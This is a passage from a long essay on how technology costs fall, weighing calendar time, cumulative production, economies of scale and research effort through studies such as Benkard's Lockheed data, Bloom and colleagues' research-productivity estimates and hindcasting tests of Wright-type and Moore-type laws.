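Cumulative production never falls, so a Wright-type law implies that experience lasts forever. Lockheed's records for the 250 L-1011s it built between 1970 and 1984 contradict this. The labour needed for each plane fell to 226,000 hours by the 112th, about a sixth of what the first took. Benkard found that an ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 30% fitted these early planes well, but such a curve cannot explain why later planes took more labour.

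Benkard instead let experience depreciate. Each month, the company keeps a fraction δ of its experience E and adds the month's output q:

E(next month) = δ·E + q

The data implied a δ of about 0.96, so 61% of experience remained after a year. Yearly output varied between 4 and 42 planes, and layoffs and retraining during slow periods probably caused much of the loss. Under the union contract, a single vacancy could move workers through as many as ten positions. Benkard also tried adding calendar time to the ordinary learning curve, but rejected the result because it implied that Lockheed's technology got worse every year.

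If δ is 0.96 and output is steady, experience levels off at 25 months' production. A company making two planes a month would never have more than about 50 planes' worth of useful experience. Its costs would depend on recent output and would stop falling unless production sped up.

Losses this large may occur only in firms that build a few very complicated products by hand. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting in wartime shipyards than earlier studies had, and possibly none. A paradigm should also lose less than a single firm, because much of its knowledge is in machines, designs and publications, which remain when workers leave.

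### Economies of scale

In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers divided the work and made 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that the same workers could not have made 20 pins a day each on their own. The gain came from the scale of production. Mishina observed that Smith's reasons for it (greater dexterity, less time lost between tasks, and better machines) closely match Theodore Wright's reasons for the falling cost of aeroplanes.

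Economies of scale and learning from past production are hard to separate for the same reason that time and production are. If cumulative production Z grows exponentially at rate g, yearly output is gZ. Suppose cost depends only on yearly output, as K·(gZ)^(−s), where K is a constant and s measures the economies of scale. Cost then follows a Wright-type law in Z with w = s, and an analyst would report a learning rate even though past production had no effect on cost.

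Learning and economies of scale can be distinguished when output stops growing, because learning continues to reduce costs while economies of scale bring no further savings. If output falls, the loss of scale should raise costs. Benkard found that adding the rate of production to Lockheed's learning curve explained little, and labour per plane and output rose together in the second half of the programme, the opposite of what economies of scale would predict. Defects at the car plant fell although its equipment did not change, and Lieberman's estimates for chemicals also suggest that scale matters less than learning. The evidence from wartime factories is more mixed, since Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked much of one shipyard's apparent learning to extra capital and lower quality.

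When costs fall because of economies of scale, cumulative production is a poor measure of a technology's age. A surge in output would lower costs, but they would rise again once output returned to its old level, and the surge would have used up none of the paradigm's remaining improvements.

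## The case for research effort

Someone has to work out an improvement before a factory can use it. If that research causes progress, calendar time and cumulative production are only correlated with progress, because a field that lasts for decades and sells more each year usually does more research too.

Richard Foster argued in 1986 that technologies improve through engineering effort rather than the passage of time, and his version of the S-curve plots performance against effort. A plot against years doesn't separate the difficulty of the remaining problems from the number of people working on them, so a field can look exhausted when its companies have only cut their research budgets.

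Murray (2008), in *Managing Innovation & Entrepreneurship*, illustrates Foster's curve with phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies spent about 100 person-years looking for better ways to make it from naphthalene, and the yield improved steadily. They spent another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 and achieved little. Naphthalene contains more carbon than the product needs, so a pound of it can yield only about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride. Orthoxylene, another raw material, can yield 1.4 pounds, but it was too expensive to compete until advances in oil refining made it more plentiful in the early 1960s.

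The example shows a paradigm reaching a limit, but it is weak evidence for plotting progress against effort. The companies averaged 5.6 person-years of research a year before 1958 and 5 a year afterwards, so a plot against calendar years would have almost the same shape. Another of Murray's charts covers instruments that send data from oil wells during drilling. Its axis is labelled research effort but marked in product generations of about three years each, so it is a plot against time. Murray lists the choice between time and effort as an unresolved issue, and cites disk-drive data from Clayton Christensen that look different on the two axes.

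### Research behind the learning curve

Better evidence comes from a large American chemical producer that kept records of both research and production. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 of its specialty chemicals, then used its cost and research records and the knowledge of its staff to find out why costs fell faster for some chemicals than for others.

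Cost fell most consistently with output where the company had specifically tried to reduce cost, usually through research on the production process. Experience of making the chemical generally had not prompted or guided this research. Past output mattered because managers used it to judge future sales.

Suppose that $200,000 of research would cut the cost of a chemical by $1 a kilogram. The research pays for itself only if the company expects to sell more than 200,000 kilograms. Managers are more likely to expect this of a chemical that has already sold well, so the popular chemicals get the research and become cheaper. Cost and cumulative production are then closely related, even if nobody has learned anything by making the product.

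Production still matters in this account, because expected sales give a company its reason to do research. A surge in output that managers expected to last would probably lead to more research, while a brief one might not. A company confident of future orders could also do the research before output rose.

In *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*, Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) studied product-level records from Indian manufacturers from 1988 to 2012. For quite a few products, the price rose as a firm's cumulative production grew, the opposite of what a Wright-type law predicts. They suspect that these firms were making better products, since the pattern varied with spending on research and capital. They also concluded that deliberate effort shapes improvement and that repetition alone is not enough, though they describe their evidence on quality as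 circumstantial.

The improvement at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied is harder to attribute to research, because defects fell too quickly for a formal research programme to be the cause. A defender of research effort can count the hours that managers and engineers spent tracing faults, but they could trace those faults only because the plant was making cars. Research therefore explains progress over decades more convincingly than it explains a factory's first few months with a new model.

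### Moore's law and the number of researchers

The best-known evidence on research effort concerns computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the research behind this trend in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

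The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts hardly changed. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The number of years per doubling stayed constant while the amount of research per doubling rose, which seems to support calendar time as the measure. But if time is the real cause, the industry's continued hiring needs another explanation. The extra researchers could have achieved nothing, in which case the staff of 1971 would have produced the chips of 2014 on the same date. Some of the spending may have been wasteful, since established firms can use research to defend their market position, but it is much less plausible that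 competing companies paid for an 18-fold increase over four decades and got no technical progress from it.

Calendar time may instead have predicted progress because each step was harder than the last and companies hired as many researchers as they needed to stay on schedule. The industry often treated the doubling of transistor counts as a target, which gives this explanation some support. But research would still be the cause of progress, and the calendar would predict it only because companies adjusted their effort to fit the schedule. If research became much cheaper, they could adopt a faster one.

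Supporters of research effort also have to explain why growth in transistor counts did not speed up as the number of researchers rose. If every researcher always added the same percentage to transistor counts, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have made growth 18 times faster. Supporters must therefore suppose that the problems became harder at just the rate needed to cancel the increase in effort. A standard economic model predicts this, so it need not be a coincidence.

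### The idea production function

Economists model the output of research with an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the most common version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced:

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort at a given moment. The constant θ sets the overall speed of progress. The parallelisation exponent λ determines how much a larger research workforce helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate work or get in one another's way.

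The meaning of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

If β is positive, growth slows as the technology advances, unless research effort increases. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If λ and β are both zero, the growth rate is θ, and the equation becomes a Moore-type law in which research has no effect.

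This removes the apparent coincidence in the chip data. Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate g_S. The growth rate of the technology, g_A, then settles at

g_A = λ·g_S/β

If progress is temporarily faster than this rate, the remaining problems get harder more quickly, which slows progress down. If it is slower, difficulty rises more slowly and growing research effort speeds progress up again. Exponential growth in research effort therefore leads to exponential growth in performance, with each doubling of performance requiring more researchers than the last.

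To see how progress depends on total research, collect the terms in A on one side of the original equation:

A^(β−1)·dA = θ·S^λ·dt

Integrating from a starting level A₀ gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθE

Here E is the total of S^λ over time, or cumulative effective effort. Once E is large enough for the starting level not to matter,

A ≈ (βθE)^(1/β)

Performance is proportional to a power of cumulative effective research effort, E. If cost is inversely proportional to performance, then cost falls as E^(−1/β). This has the same form as Wright's law, with cumulative research effort in place of cumulative production and a learning exponent w of 1/β.

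With λ = 1, a hundred researchers working for ten years and a thousand working for one year contribute the same E and so bring the technology to the same level. With λ = 0.75, the larger group would take about 1.8 years, because ten times as many researchers work only 5.6 times as fast.

In the equation, every doubling of E improves performance by the same percentage, however advanced the technology is. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops. The claim that a paradigm runs out after a finite amount of research effort therefore needs an extra assumption, such as the 1.2-pound limit on the yield from naphthalene or the fixed population of possible methods in Muth's search model. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not, by itself, show that a paradigm will run out.

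### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues estimated β by assuming λ = 1 and dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The table lists their estimates for several fields and the gain each estimate implies when cumulative research doubles. The ranges for crops depend on which kinds of research they counted.

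| Measure of progress | β | Gain from doubling cumulative research, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| Sales of US listed firms | 1.1 | 88% |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 23% |
| Wheat yields | 3.7–6.8 | 11–21% |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 10–17% |

Chips have the lowest β in the study, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. Bloom and colleagues explain that research on chips grew unusually fast, so the industry worked through its easier ideas sooner. Demand for better chips was high enough to justify the growing expense.

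If the industry had kept its 1971 research workforce, these estimates imply that, with β at 0.2, transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. Under a Moore-type law, the smaller workforce would have made no difference. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal here, but the calculation assumes that research caused the growth and cannot test whether it did.

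Research productivity does not always fall. On one measure, research on cotton yields became slightly more productive between 1969 and 2009. The productivity of cancer research, measured by the years of life saved per clinical trial, rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply, from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The cancer pattern resembles Foster's S-curve, in which returns rise before they fall. The idea production function with a positive β cannot reproduce the early rise, because in that model every advance makes the next one harder.

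The chip data also leave λ uncertain. When effort and performance both grow steadily, a forecaster can estimate only the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or r. For chips it is about 5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 fit the trend equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly increased tenfold, progress would initially become ten times faster in the first case and only 3.2 times faster in the second. A forecaster therefore cannot predict the effect of a sudden surge in effort from estimates of r based on a period of gradual growth.

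Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers, who are presumably less productive. They also reasoned that economists have no agreed value for λ, and that a lower one would reduce the fall in research productivity without removing it. With λ = 0.75, for example, research productivity for chips falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. However, Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that λ may be lower in the short run, because doubling research within a year could cause more duplication than expanding it gradually. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

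A useful measure of research effort should explain a technology's history better than a model in which λ is zero and research has no effect. Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures does so to a statistically significant degree. Research may still matter, since a steadily growing input adds little to the fit of a trend that is already smooth. But the result means that belief in research as the cause often rests more on economic reasoning and detailed case studies than on performance curves.

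### Two-factor learning curves

Research and production could both matter. A two-factor learning curve includes them in a single equation:

C = a·Z^(−w)·R^(−v)

Z is cumulative production or installed capacity, R is cumulative research, and a is a constant. Analysts usually measure R by spending and sometimes by patents. The exponent w gives the rate of learning by doing, the fall in cost when Z doubles and R stays the same, and v likewise gives the rate of learning by research.

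An ordinary learning curve leaves out research effort, R, so savings from research appear to come from production. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, used the two-factor curve to separate the two effects for a range of electricity-generation technologies. He added a second equation for the effect of cost on installed capacity, because cheaper technologies attract more buyers. Research generally had a higher learning rate than learning by doing, which was not stronger at any of the four stages of development studied. Ordinary learning curves overstated the effect of production, especially for newer technologies.

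These results fit the case for research, but they are fragile. An earlier preprint of *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* reported the reverse, with generally higher rates for learning by doing. In the 2007 version, the cost equation had no time trend, so Jamasb could attribute falling costs only to research or capacity. The capacity equation had one, but Jamasb dropped it where it was statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign. The study therefore compares research with production but provides little evidence about calendar time.

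The instability has the same source as Sahal's identity. If production grows at rate g_Z and cumulative research at rate g_R, cost falls at the rate

m = w·g_Z + v·g_R

Many pairs of w and v satisfy this equation. The table uses a technology whose cost falls 8% a year while its cumulative production grows 25% and its cumulative research grows 10%.

| w | v | Learning by doing | Learning by research |
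|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 10% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0% | 43% |

All three rows fit the same cost record perfectly. Real growth is not smooth, so real data provide some evidence about which row is right, but a few unusual years can strongly affect the answer.

The equation also assumes that research and production can replace each other without limit, so a company could keep cutting costs through research alone, without making any more units. In *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms*, Boucher (2021) argues for considering a different formula for private companies and notes that most previous studies concerned publicly funded research on renewable energy.

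Knowledge may also go out of date. Barreto and Kypreos (2004), in *Endogenizing R&D and market experience in the "bottom-up" energy-systems ERIS model*, replaced total research spending with a knowledge stock, in which spending takes time to produce results and old knowledge loses value. Like Lockheed's depreciating experience, this stock levels off if yearly additions stay constant, so costs would stop falling even if the technology could still improve a lot. A forecaster who used total spending would wrongly conclude that the technology had little room left to improve.

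### Measuring research effort

Research spending is an imperfect measure of effort, partly because wages rise over time, so a constant budget hires fewer people each year. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this by dividing spending by wages, but errors can remain. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a large field doubles its spending, it may bid up the price of research or hire people less productive than those already there.

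Analysts must also decide whose research to count. For chips, the increase in research effort since 1971 ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research they treat as relevant. If they count only Intel's, the increase is 347-fold, because Intel was new in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research that year. The choice greatly affects forecasts. With λ = 1, a doubling of cumulative research multiplies transistor counts by about 160 on the narrowest industry-wide count, by 24 on the broadest, and by 6 if only Intel's research is counted.

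In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting scientific publications. Between 1975 and 2006, publications on cancer increased 3.5-fold, while those reporting clinical trials increased 14-fold. Research productivity so measured fell by a factor of only 1.2 when they counted all cancer publications, but by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only those reporting clinical trials.

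Changes in the law can also alter the number of patents without any change in research. An analyst who measured effort by patents would then find that performance barely responded to changes in their number, and would estimate a λ close to zero.

Research budgets omit some effort, such as the work of the engineers who traced faults at the car plant. If early records omit more of it than later ones, research effort will seem to have grown faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this error for chips by including early firms, such as Fairchild, that have since disappeared or become obscure.

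A field may also benefit from research done in other fields. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers cannot explain their main result, because outside help should make a field's own researchers appear more productive, not less. Spillovers are a greater problem when plotting performance against effort. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom's team on a case it had to abandon, the falling price of artificial light. Research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and the team could not construct a series that covered all the relevant research. Estimates therefore exist only for fields where researchers could match effort to results, and these fields may not be typical.

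In software, research effort includes computing power as well as people. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can miss growth in the resources they use for experiments. If a chess-engine team keeps the same staff but gets ten times as many computers, it can test many more changes to its program, but an analyst who counts only people would measure no increase in effort.

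## Whether past cost data can tell time from production

Calendar time and cumulative production give different forecasts only when production departs from steady exponential growth. Researchers have tested which would have predicted known costs more accurately, and in the largest comparison cumulative production did slightly better. This small difference is weak evidence about why costs fall, because production grew almost exponentially in nearly every record.

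### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues made this comparison with the Performance Curve Database, a public collection of cost and production records at the Santa Fe Institute. They took the data from research articles, government reports and market research. They used every record that included both the unit price or cost and the amount produced for at least ten years without a gap, as long as the unit kept the same function. This left 62 technologies, including chemicals, hardware, energy and some other products, with records of 10 to 39 years.

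They tested six laws. In the table, t is the year, q is the year's output and Z is cumulative production including that year, so Z − q is the total through the previous year. The other letters are constants that a forecaster fits to the data.

| Law | Formula | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore-type | C = A·exp(−mt) | Passing years |
| Wright-type | C = B·Z^(−w) | All production so far |
| Lagged Wright-type | C = B·(Z − q)^(−w) | All production up to last year |
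| Goddard | C = K·q^(−s) | This year's output |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | C = B·q^(−s)·(Z − q)^(−w) | This year's output and earlier production |
| Nordhaus | C = A·exp(−ht)·Z^(−w) | Passing years and all production so far |

Goddard's law, from the 1982 article *Debunking the Learning Curve*, attributes falling costs entirely to economies of scale. None of the six laws includes research effort. Even the law named after Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen uses only production, although they found that research accounted for most of the cost reductions at the chemical company they studied. The comparison therefore cannot show whether research would have predicted costs better than time or production.

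### Scoring the forecasts

Hindcasting means testing a forecasting rule on past data. Nagy and colleagues picked a year in a record, fitted each law to the data from before that year, and forecast the cost in later years. They repeated this from other starting years and measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half.

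The researchers scored Wright-type forecasts using the production that the industry actually reached, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. This extra information could favour the Wright-type law even if production has no effect on cost. Suppose that a new material makes a product unexpectedly cheap, and buyers respond by ordering more. The Wright-type law would then correctly forecast a lower cost from the higher production, even though the lower cost caused the extra production.

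Forecasts of the distant future are less accurate than forecasts of next year, so an average over all errors would depend on how many long-range forecasts it included. Nagy and colleagues instead modelled how errors grow. After trying several transformations, they found that the square root of the absolute log error rises roughly in a straight line:

√|error| = a + b·h

Here h is the number of years between the forecast and its target. Each law has its own a and b, and the model adjusts both for each technology, treating the adjustment as a random draw from a single distribution. This takes 16 parameters, compared with 620 for a separate line for each combination of law and technology.

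Dropping the Nordhaus law left 37,745 forecast errors, or 7,549 for each of the five remaining laws. The errors are far from independent, because one unusual year can distort dozens of forecasts from the same record. The model therefore allows errors to be correlated when their starting years or target years are close together.

Estimates of a ranged from 0.16 to 0.19, and estimates of b from 0.024 to 0.028. The 2.5% a year given in the abstract is the typical growth rate of the root of the error, not of the error itself. With an a of 0.17, a b of 0.025 and logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

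Nagy and colleagues used the Moore-type law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). Each range covers only a typical error, so the true cost could easily fall outside it.

### A narrow win for production

The Wright-type law gave the best forecasts, with the Moore-type law close behind. The Moore-type law's errors grew slightly faster as forecasts looked further ahead, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

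The choice of law mattered much less than the choice of technology. With a at 0.17, the lowest and highest values of b among the laws give typical errors of a factor of 2.6 and 3.4 after twenty years. The adjustments for individual technologies changed b by between −0.018 and +0.015. Applied to an average b of 0.025, they give typical twenty-year errors of a factor of 1.2 for the most predictable technology and 8.7 for the least. Overall, technologies differed about ten times as much as laws did. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

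Erin Baker, an engineering professor who did not work on the study, called the two laws' equally good fit "surprising and useful" in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. Sahal's identity makes the equal fit less surprising.

The Nordhaus law fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecast errors, so Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. This is a typical result of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable constants fits random variation in the data. Suppose that cost falls by 8% a year while cumulative production grows by 25%. An h of 0.08 with a w of 0 fits this perfectly, and so does an h of −0.17 with a w of 1. If production growth then slows to 15%, the first pair of constants still predicts an 8% annual fall in cost, but the second predicts a 2% rise. In a short record, small random variations can determine which pair a forecaster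 gets. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen also has an extra constant, and its errors grew significantly faster than those of the Wright-type law.

Goddard's law, which predicts cost from yearly output, did significantly worse than all the others at short range. Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative production contains information that yearly output does not, and that firms probably learn from production as well as gaining from economies of scale. Because the difference was small, they thought scale was important too.

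The argument for learning is weaker than it looks, because yearly output fluctuates much more than cumulative production. If output halves in a recession, Goddard's law with an s of 0.32 predicts an immediate 25% rise in cost, while a Wright-type law predicts almost no change. If cost follows a smooth trend for some unrelated reason, the Wright-type law will give better short-range forecasts just because its predictions are smoother. Industries whose output fell for years would provide a better test, but Nagy and colleagues noted that such declines were rare in their data.

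### Why the result reveals little about causes

Nagy and colleagues checked Sahal's identity by estimating the learning exponent w for each of the 62 technologies and comparing it with m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. The two values were close. Some records fitted an exponential poorly, but many of those were short or noisy.

We would expect this agreement whether or not production reduces costs, as in Clancy's solar example. The Wright-type law's narrow advantage therefore depends on the small departures from exponential growth in these records and on the information about future sales used in its forecasts.

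Nagy and colleagues wrote that researchers would need "a sufficient number of examples where production does not increase exponentially" to tell which law is right, which the database did not have.

Even data from a thousand technologies with steady exponential growth would leave the causes of m, g and w unknown, though it would give very precise estimates of their values. A few technologies with large, long-lasting changes in production would be more informative, especially if the changes happened for reasons unrelated to cost. The domains in which Magee and colleagues found steady improvement despite uneven growth in patents come closer to this, but patents are a rough measure of research effort, not production.

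### Information technology over more than a century

Another test of a Moore-type law is whether its rate stays constant over a much longer period. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of how well machines store, transmit and process information, covering both raw performance and performance relative to cost. Five of the six records begin in the nineteenth century, and each includes only devices that were the best of their time.

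They fitted a curve that can rise more slowly than an exponential, at the same rate, or faster:

y = (1 + k(a + bt))^(1/k)

Here y is performance, and a, b and k are constants. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When k is negative, the doubling time shortens every year by 0.69 years times the size of k. With a k of −0.1, for example, it shortens by about 25 days a year.

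The estimates of k were negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so an exponential with a constant rate described the whole period poorly. Taken literally, the fitted curve reaches infinite performance on a particular date. That is physically impossible, so progress would have to fall below the curve before then. The estimates of that date were too uncertain to be useful.

Progress may have accelerated abruptly rather than smoothly. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials with different rates, joined at a break. On a score that penalises extra constants, this model did better than the smooth curve for five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to choose between them. They warned that all these curves were fitted to past data and may not predict the future, since they had not tested them by hindcasting.

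In the 2013 comparison, Nagy and colleagues took this acceleration as a sign that a Moore-type law is a reasonable approximation only over short periods and might do significantly worse than a Wright-type law over long ones. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The 2011 analysis used dates and performance but no production figures, so it could reject a constant rate of improvement but could not test a Wright-type law. Such a law could explain the acceleration if cumulative production of information technology also grew at an increasing rate, but growing research effort could explain it too.

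The records also span several paradigms. The computing series starts with mechanical calculators and continues through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm could have improved at its own constant rate, with later ones improving faster. The overall trend would then be faster than exponential, even though a Moore-type law held within every paradigm. The 2011 results are therefore evidence against extrapolating a single rate across paradigms, but weaker evidence on whether one paradigm lasts for a fixed time or a fixed amount of effort.

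### How a running total hides changes in output

Lafond and colleagues showed that good and bad years in an industry usually do not separate the two laws, because they affect cumulative production much less than yearly output. Suppose that an industry has made 400 units in total and expects to make 100 this year, but a recession cuts output to 50. Yearly output is half of what the industry expected, but cumulative production is only 10% lower, at 450 units instead of 500. At a 20% learning rate, cost would be about 3% higher than without the recession. That effect would be hard to detect, because for most of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, the yearly change in cost typically differed from its average by more than 4%.

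They derived a general formula for this smoothing. If yearly output grows at an average rate g, and its growth rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ_q, the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation σ_Z of about

σ_Z = σ_q·√tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is below 1 for positive growth, so cumulative production varies less than output. When g is 0.25, a σ_q of 0.20 gives a σ_Z of 0.07. The smoothing is greatest in slow-growing industries because one year's output is a small part of their cumulative total.

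Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again using different statistics. Nagy and colleagues had related the level of cost to the level of production, which is risky because any two quantities that rise or fall steadily will appear related. Lafond and colleagues saw warning signs of this in about half of their records, so they related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production. They fitted the laws to six years of data at a time and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, again using the actual production for those years.

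When the Wright-type law's forecast was too high, the Moore-type law's usually was too, and by a similar amount. The Wright-type law was slightly more accurate overall. Its advantage was clearest at the longest range, where there were few forecasts. For solar panels, based on 41 years of data, the Wright-type law implied a cost decline of 11.39% a year if production kept growing at its past rate, and the Moore-type law implied 11.42%.

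In contrast, an earlier test by Stephan Alberth in 2008 found that experience curves were vastly superior to a time trend, according to Lafond and colleagues. Alberth forecast costs over a number of doublings of cumulative production instead of a number of years, and used different data and methods, so the results are not directly comparable.

The 51 records are also not a fair sample. They come from published studies of experience curves, whose authors may have preferred products that fitted the curve well, and a large share are chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose output had grown. This excluded electric ranges, whose output had not grown at all, even though flat production is one of the conditions under which the two laws' predictions differ.

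Most records also begin long after the product was invented. Lafond and colleagues estimated how much an industry had made before its record began by assuming that output had previously grown at the same average rate as during the record. This builds some exponential growth into the data and gives odd results for mature products. Milk production grew by only 0.8% a year, so the assumption implies that farmers had already produced about 125 years' worth of milk at the initial rate. At that pace, cumulative production takes almost a century to double, longer than the 78-year record. The estimated learning rate for milk, 83% per doubling, is therefore an extrapolation beyond the data.

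### When a Wright-type forecast should win

Lafond and colleagues also worked out how accurate each law should be if production really does determine cost. Suppose that a forecaster has n past yearly changes and looks h years ahead. If production has grown steadily, the expected squared error of the Moore-type forecast is

σ²·(h + h²/n)

and that of the Wright-type forecast is

σ²·(h + (h²/n)·G²/(g² + σ_Z²))

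σ measures the random yearly changes in cost, and g and G are the past and future growth rates of cumulative production. In both formulas, the standalone h term is the error from future random changes, which no forecaster can avoid. The rest comes from misestimating the rate of decline or the learning exponent.

If production keeps growing at a constant rate, G equals g and σ_Z is zero, so the two formulas are identical. The Wright-type forecast improves as σ_Z increases, because a forecaster can estimate the effect of production more precisely after seeing production grow at different rates. With five past changes, a ten-year horizon and growth averaging 25%, a σ_Z of 0.07 reduces the typical error by only about 2%, while a σ_Z of 0.25 would reduce it by 18%.

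Few of the 51 technologies had production that varied so much. The table shows the five whose cumulative production varied most. Its last two columns give the typical yearly change in cost that each law did not explain, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Technology | Variability of yearly output (σ_q) | Variability of cumulative production (σ_Z) | Unexplained by Moore-type law | Unexplained by Wright-type law |
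|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Magnesium | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.097 |

If production determined cost, the Wright-type law should fit all five records better than the Moore-type law. It clearly does so only for titanium sponge, the raw form of titanium metal. For laser diodes, the Moore-type law should have left about 0.28 unexplained because of swings in production, but it left only 0.20. Five records of 12 to 39 years are not enough to settle the question, especially since production may take more than a year to affect cost. But these were the cases where a Wright-type law had the best chance to stand out, and they do not consistently favour it.

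A lasting surge in production should make the laws easier to tell apart than yearly swings do, but even then the difference can be hard to see in a short record. Suppose that the Wright-type law is right, with a learning rate of 20%, and that cost also changes at random by about 10% a year, somewhat less than it did for solar panels. Production has been growing by 25% a year and then begins to grow by 50%. Cost now falls faster, which the Wright-type forecast includes and the Moore-type forecast misses. However, any error in the estimated learning exponent now has twice as much effect on the Wright-type forecast, because production grows twice as fast.

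With only five past changes to learn from, both forecasts would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.6 after ten years. With 20, the typical error would be a factor of 1.7 for the Wright-type forecast and 2.4 for the Moore-type one. A researcher who hindcast this surge from short records could therefore find no difference between the laws, even though only one was true. Detecting the difference would take longer records, or many technologies that went through similar surges.

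### Solar power after exponential growth

The most recent data still do not settle the question. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) collects about 20,000 data points on solar and wind power, including costs for more than 60 countries. Like Lieberman's comparison of many chemicals, national data could in principle help separate the effect of time from that of production, because countries build solar plants at different rates.

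They tested this on the non-panel costs of solar plants, such as other equipment, installation and permits. One model related a country's costs to worldwide solar capacity, and another to the country's own capacity. A third assumed that costs fell at the same yearly rate in every country, regardless of capacity. A fourth gave each country its own learning exponent, and it was the only one that did visibly worse, because it overfitted the short national records. The other three were about equally accurate in forecasts from five-year windows of data.

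Capacity had grown roughly exponentially in most countries, so the models made similar predictions. Solar costs also fell together around the world, so by one statistical measure the records of 42 countries contained only about as much information as five independent records.

Baumgärtner and Farmer chose the model based on worldwide capacity, but their reasons are not evidence against calendar time. The time-based model treated each country's costs as independent, and so predicted that they would diverge. National costs instead tended to return to the global average within several years, probably because countries learned from one another. A time-based model with a single global trend could also have allowed for this convergence. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not test the two laws on global costs because they had only one short global series each for solar and wind.

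Solar power should eventually provide a better test, because its capacity cannot keep growing at its past rate. Both the panels and the rest of a solar plant have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. If this continues, electricity from an average new solar plant will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. A Wright-type law gives the same answer only if capacity keeps growing at its past rate. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Under plausible slowdown scenarios, the Wright-type law gives a 2050 cost of $12–15 per megawatt-hour.

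At a decline of 12% a year, that gap amounts to a delay of three to five years. For wind, the choice of law makes little difference. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in decades, even though capacity has grown enormously, possibly because larger turbines are harder to install. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to approach a floor of about $35.

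For solar, the difference between the two forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty in each. Changes in material prices, for example, could easily move costs by that much. A cost of $8 or $14 in 2050 would fit either law.

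## Whether a surge in production speeds improvement: evidence from the Second World War

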